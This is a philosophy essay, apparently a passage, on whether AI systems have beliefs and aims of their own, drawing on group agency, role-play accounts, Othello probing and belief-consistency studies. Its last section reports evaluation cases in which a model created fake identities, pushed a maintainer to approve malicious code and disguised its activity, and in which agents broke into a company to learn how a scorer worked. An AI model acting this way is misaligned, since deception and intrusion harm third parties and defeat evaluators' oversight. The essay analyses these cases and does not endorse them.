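List defines an agent as something with beliefs, goals and the ability to act on them, whatever it is made of. In 2021 he compared companies and other group agents with AI systems. Fourie (2026) writes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that List thinks agency can exist in biological, social or electronic "hardware". On this view, a university, which runs on people, and a suitable program, which runs on chips, would both be agents.

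List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because their algorithms alone don't adequately capture what they can do. He treats our success in explaining a system by its beliefs as evidence that it has them, not as what having them consists in. In the same way, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but her ability to drive doesn't consist in having one. If he is right, interpreters play no part in making it true that an AI system believes something.

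### Systems without members

Every company has people among its parts, while an AI system's makers need not stay involved once they have built it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), which discusses whether AI systems should be legal persons, argues that the comparison with companies fails partly for this reason. We can trace a company's decisions to human beings, but an AI system's actions may puzzle even its creators. Tracing a decision isn't always easy, since the hall committee reached a conclusion that none of its members accepted, but we still know who voted. This difference may be a good reason not to make AI systems legal persons. It also suggests that an AI system's beliefs, if it has any, depend less on people than a company's do.

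Suppose a hotel uses an AI system that reads the stock records each night, works out what linen the hotel will need and orders it. If everyone at the firm that built the system vanished tonight, it would still order sheets tomorrow, whereas the hall committee couldn't call a builder without its members.

The changed-intentions test gives a similar result. Suppose the system's builders had cared only about impressing investors and had never thought about linen. With the same network and records, the system would still seem to have a state about how many sheets are left, because the builders' thoughts aren't part of the process that counts the sheets. The committee's case differs because its members' thoughts were part of the process that produced its conclusion, so when they meant a different roof, the conclusion was about a different roof.

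The people who write the records matter more here. If they had always used "sheets" to mean writing paper, it would be hard to say whether the system had a true belief about paper or a false one about linen. But the same is true of a new clerk who knows the stock only from the records, and nobody would conclude from this that her beliefs aren't her own.

The lone-attitude test doesn't separate the linen system from a committee. The system may conclude that the hotel will run out of pillowcases on Thursday when no person has done the calculation, and a committee can believe something that no member believes.

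Some AI systems are closer to committees. If the linen system sent every doubtful order to a manager and did whatever she said, its view of those orders would partly consist of hers. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during fine-tuning differ from this manager because the chatbot no longer consults them once their ratings have changed the network's weights. An institution could also consist entirely of AI systems that vote or divide up work. Its beliefs would depend on those systems as the hall committee's beliefs depend on its human members.

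### Beliefs that belong to a role

Shanahan warned in 2022 that as language models get better at imitating human language, we become more inclined to see them as more human than they are. The next year he and his colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can use words like "believes" without making this mistake. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), that role-play lets us "draw on the fund of folk psychological concepts" that we use for people.

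On this account, "the assistant believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" is like "Hamlet believes that Claudius murdered his father". Shanahan and his colleagues avoided strong claims about whether the models have mental states. Shevlin calls a stronger view "mere roleplayers". It holds that the models have no mental states, and that describing them as if they did is useful but never literally true.

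If the only beliefs involved are those of the character an AI system plays, then what that character "believes" depends partly on what people wrote and how a competent reader would understand it. Developers specify a helpful assistant, the training text shows how such a character would talk, and the user plays along.

The role-play account explains some strange statements well. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address "in person" and said it would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, and nothing it could do fitted these claims, but a shopkeeper in a story might say such things.

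Shevlin's first objection is that many users don't treat chatbots as fiction, and that companies design some chatbots to keep users from doing so. He cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. But the question was about consciousness, and someone could think a chatbot's feelings are made up and still believe that it literally knows some geography. Shevlin presents this objection as mainly practical. It shows that the advice to treat chatbots as role-playing may be hard to follow, but not that the advice is mistaken.

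His other objection is that role-play requires someone to play the role. An improvising actor's character sounds angry because the actor really intends to portray him as angry. If nobody is behind the chatbot's character, it is unclear why we can predict so well what the character will do.

A defender might compare the chatbot's text to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. The result can make sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks the comparison fits models that have only been pre-trained, which drift between voices. It fits current assistants less well, since they keep to one character, search the web and take in new information. If an assistant reads this morning's timetable and finds a connection through Leeds, the stories it learned from can't have contained that connection.

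This shows that something in the system must keep track of the timetable, but not that the system shares every belief of the character. Suppose a chatbot is playing a sailor who fears falling off the edge of the earth, and the user interrupts to ask how long a flight from London to Tokyo takes. If the chatbot answers correctly, the states behind that answer are better candidates for its own beliefs than anything it said as the sailor. An ordinary assistant's beliefs may not differ from the system's in this way, since when it books the train through Leeds, the traveller gets a real seat.

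### Belief as a matter of degree

Shevlin suggests that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He distinguishes "deep" mental states, which require particular mechanisms, from "shallow" ones, which don't. Nausea is deep, because it involves specific processes in the body. Belief is shallower. When a friend avoids meat and campaigns against eating it, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong, and we don't examine her brain first.

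He also thinks a state can be more or less like a typical belief in several respects, such as how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states, and how much emotion goes with it. People with Capgras delusion, for example, say an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into their wider picture of the world. Some philosophers call the delusion a state halfway between belief and imagination. A language model's states might be typical in some respects and not others. They cover far more subjects than a chess computer's, but many last only as long as a conversation, and they probably lack the feelings that often accompany human beliefs.

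There are two common reasons for denying even this much, and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither is decisive. One is that the models' abilities are fragile. Language models sometimes fail when somebody slightly rewords a task, which raises the suspicion that they have memorised the answers, as we would suspect of a student who did well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests.

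Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have another explanation. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. People make similar mistakes. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. This reply is fair if there is independent evidence for the other explanation, as there is in the "strawberry" case. If defenders of machine belief could explain away every failure without such evidence, no result would count against them.

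The other reason is that models are trained on human writing, which is full of phrases like "I think" and "I want", so they will produce these phrases whether or not they think or want anything. Shevlin accepts this as a reason to distrust what models say about their own mental states, but it doesn't undermine other evidence. A child also learns to say "I think" from other people, and we can still find out what she thinks by watching what she does.

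For Shevlin, then, whether a model believes something depends mainly on how it responds, reasons and acts, and people matter only to how it came to be that way. He acknowledges that this leaves open what gives a model's states their content. If that content comes from human words, people would help determine what the model believes, even if they didn't help make it a believer.

### A board inside a network

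The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take up that question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They list five conditions that theories have placed on representing the world:

1. The system's internal states carry information about the world.
2. Those states help to cause what the system does.
3. Reasoning with them follows familiar patterns.
4. Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
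5. They arose through some process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five. Only the last is about history, and in a language model's case the selection is training.

Their main example is a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves in Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Othello is played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The researchers gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it learned to give legal moves a high probability. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

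The researchers trained probes, small programs whose only input is the model's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the model's activity to match a board on which one disc was different. The model then favoured moves that were legal on the altered board.

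This is the sort of evidence List asks for when he says a mental state must make a difference to an action. In his example, a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She wouldn't raise it without that intention, and she would still raise it if she had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The state for a black disc on F5 seems to affect the model's moves in the same way. That state belongs to the network as it processes a particular game, with no persona or conversation to complicate the attribution.

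People may still help to determine what the state is about. As with Haugeland's pegs and dominoes, a game with different pieces might match Othello move for move, and its lists would then produce the same network. To say that the network's states are about discs, we may have to mention what people used the lists to record. This is less of a worry for a model trained on text about everything. List mentions a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found states in language models that encode where cities are and when events happened. Very few things other than places on the earth are arranged like the world's cities.

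Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that representations are enough for belief. A map on a wall represents a place but has no beliefs, because a believer must also be disposed to act on what it represents. The Othello model had learned to continue lists of moves, not to win, so it had something like a view of the board but no desires. Chatbots are better candidates for having beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive, but conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether chatbots' dispositions are stable enough.

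### Quasi-beliefs

Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot thinks it is writing code for Linux or for Windows may not care whether it really thinks. For such purposes, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces the terms quasi-belief and quasi-desire in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term and doesn't say whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

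The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that we could just as well say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the person typing, although ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in kind. A strict standard for interpretation would help separate them, since we can predict ELIZA's replies better by treating it as a table of stock responses than by attributing desires to it. The post adds that philosophers must eventually decide whether a language model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. That seems right, though the term "quasi-belief" was never meant to settle that question.

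A quasi-belief depends on people only through its history, because whether a system has one depends on how the system behaves. If Searle is right that a real belief requires something more, a chatbot could have the quasi-belief that it is writing for Linux without having any beliefs. The term is useful because those who agree with Searle and those who don't can both investigate how consistent quasi-beliefs are.

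### How consistent a model's answers are

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on three subjects: which patients to screen for kidney disease, who the werewolf is in a party game with hidden roles, and how social science experiments turned out. Each subject had 500 cases, and for each case they asked a model sixteen separate questions. One called for a numerical probability, two for a rougher estimate, and thirteen for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

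They then tried to explain all sixteen answers by a single number z between 0 and 1, which stood for the model's degree of belief, for example that the patient has the disease. If P is the probability that the model says yes to a decision, their formula was:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β · log(z / (1 − z))

Here α and β are fixed for each question, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. If a model's answers were unrelated to one another, no value of z would predict them.

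For the most capable models, z worked well. Smolin and Wilder estimated it from a model's probability estimates and used it to predict the model's decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the probability estimates. They measured how often the predictions ranked the answers correctly. Guessing would score 0.5, and the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models. They scored much lower for less capable models.

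They also checked whether wording mattered. They might tell a model to test a patient if the chance of disease is above a third, to count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accept a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. All three instructions lead to the same decision for someone who only wants the best average result. If p is the chance of illness, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is more than a third. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was worded as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this difference.

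Smolin and Wilder conclude that the term "belief" is useful for predicting what capable models will do, but admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. One reason for caution is that a hospital's risk calculator might do equally well on the kidney questions, since its sixteen answers would fit together perfectly if it gave each patient a score and compared that with a threshold. But the calculator couldn't also play a party game. In another test, Smolin and Wilder used two subjects to work out how a model's decisions depend on z, and could then predict the best models' decisions in the third.

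The party game is also a good example of an attitude that nobody else has to share. The players in the recorded games were language models, so if one concludes that the fourth player is the werewolf, perhaps no human has ever had an opinion on the question.

### Which entity has the belief

So far "the model" could mean the trained network or the network in one particular conversation. To compare them, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So if a model's reasoning leads it to suspect the fourth player, that suspicion belongs partly to this conversation. But answers from one conversation usually still helped to predict answers in another, which suggests that they also depend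 partly on the network itself.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss several candidates for the thing that has the mental states. Chalmers rejects the network considered as an abstract function, because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently from one conversation to another. Hardware is no better a candidate, because a single conversation may move from a computer in New York to one in Texas, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. List likewise thinks that free will, if an AI system has it, belongs to the whole system that the computer implements and not to the computer as a physical device.

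The remaining candidate for having beliefs and aims is the network as it runs in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. Companies sometimes switch a user to a different network during a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the last. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch matters because an instance carries more than text from one step to the next. It also stores intermediate results for each word-part and uses them again later. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, predicting what follows the 101st word-part draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions. Beckmann and Butlin offer these connections as an answer to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that successive steps have too little in common to belong to one lasting mind. Birch could reply that the same network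 would compute the same results again from the same text, so the connections add nothing beyond what the text and the network already provide.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider personas, the characters that training teaches a model to adopt. When researchers fine-tune a model to write insecure code, it may start to behave like an "evil" character in conversations unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin explain this by persona vectors, directions in the network's activity that correspond to groups of character traits. This suggests that a model's attitudes needn't all belong to the same thing. A belief that Paris is in France may belong to the network, since most of its personas will share it. A hostile aim may belong to one persona, and a belief that the user is a vegetarian belongs to one conversation.

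If a conversation has beliefs, they might seem to depend partly on the user, who has written half of it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a view of this kind, on which the chatbot's character emerges from the exchange between user and model. It compares talking to a chatbot with a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which two people sustain their characters by each keeping track of what the other has in mind.

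Whether the user partly grounds a state or only causes it seems to depend on what she is doing. Suppose she mentions that she is a vegetarian, and the chatbot later suggests a lentil recipe. She caused the state behind this suggestion, but it would have had the same content if she had been lying, and it would still be there if she had left the room. Now suppose she and the chatbot are making up a story about a sea captain called Ines, and she writes that Ines has secretly decided to sink the ship. This makes it true in the story that Ines intends to sink it. Ines's intention consists partly in what the user has written, so the user isn't informing anyone about it.

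### Aims that nobody wanted

Most of what a chatbot seems to want is something its makers or users want too, such as a helpful answer. An aim that none of them wanted is therefore a better test of whether a system's aims depend on theirs.

Fourie describes a case that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from a cyber-security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. While pursuing the test's goal, the model looked up people who maintained software, created several fake identities, and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the model, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's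 scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

Fourie treats the first case as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody gave the system but which help it reach a goal that people did give it. The testers may have wanted to find out whether Mythos 5 would deceive anyone without wanting it to do so. If a manager tells a salesman to double his sales and he starts bribing customers, the plan to bribe them is his own, even though she set the target. Similarly, people may have supplied the final goal in the test but not the plan to deceive the maintainer.

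Some philosophers would deny that there was any such plan. Fourie mentions Manuel Velasquez, who argued that a company has intentions only in an as-if sense, because real ones exist only in the conscious minds of individuals. When a company acts, he can usually point to the members whose intentions it carried out. Someone who shares his view can still say that the model only behaved as if it intended to deceive. But if no person intended the deception, they can't explain the as-if intention by tracing it to people who really had it.

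Showing that the training reward produced an aim is not enough to show that the aim isn't the system's own. For example, a model's interest in scorers could well come from training, which often rewards a model for passing tests that a program scores. A model that finds out how the scoring works may pass more of these tests.

A stronger version of this claim is that training produced a habit rather than an aim. Perhaps an agent opens files with names like "score" because doing so often came before a reward. We could test this by telling the agent exactly how the scorer works. If it was opening the files to find that out, it should stop, but a habit might continue. We could also block its usual method and see whether it finds another. An agent that stops when it has what it was looking for, and tries something new when its first method fails, is hard to describe without mentioning an aim.

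The aim might also be a pattern learned from human text. People have written a lot about hackers, and about students desperate to know what will be on an exam. A model in a similar situation might continue the text with what such a person would do. The models that turned "evil" after training on insecure code may be an example, since they seem to adopt a kind of character that nobody asked for. On the role-play account, the aim belongs to the character, and its content depends partly on how people have written about such characters.

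This explanation can also be tested. A hacker in a film may leave a mocking message for his victims even though it makes him easier to catch. If an AI agent left such a message when doing so didn't help it, the agent would seem to be following the story. If it skipped every part of the story that got in its way, the story would explain less of its behavior. Both explanations can be true, and even then the aim could be the agent's own, just as a child's love of chess is her own although she learned it from her mother.

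Even if an agent had its own aim of understanding the scorer, that aim would depend on people in one way. A program is a scorer only because people use its results to judge something, so the aim would be about something that wouldn't exist without human practices. But the aim would still be the agent's own, just as a thief's desire for a five-dollar bill is his own even though the bill exists only because of other people's attitudes.
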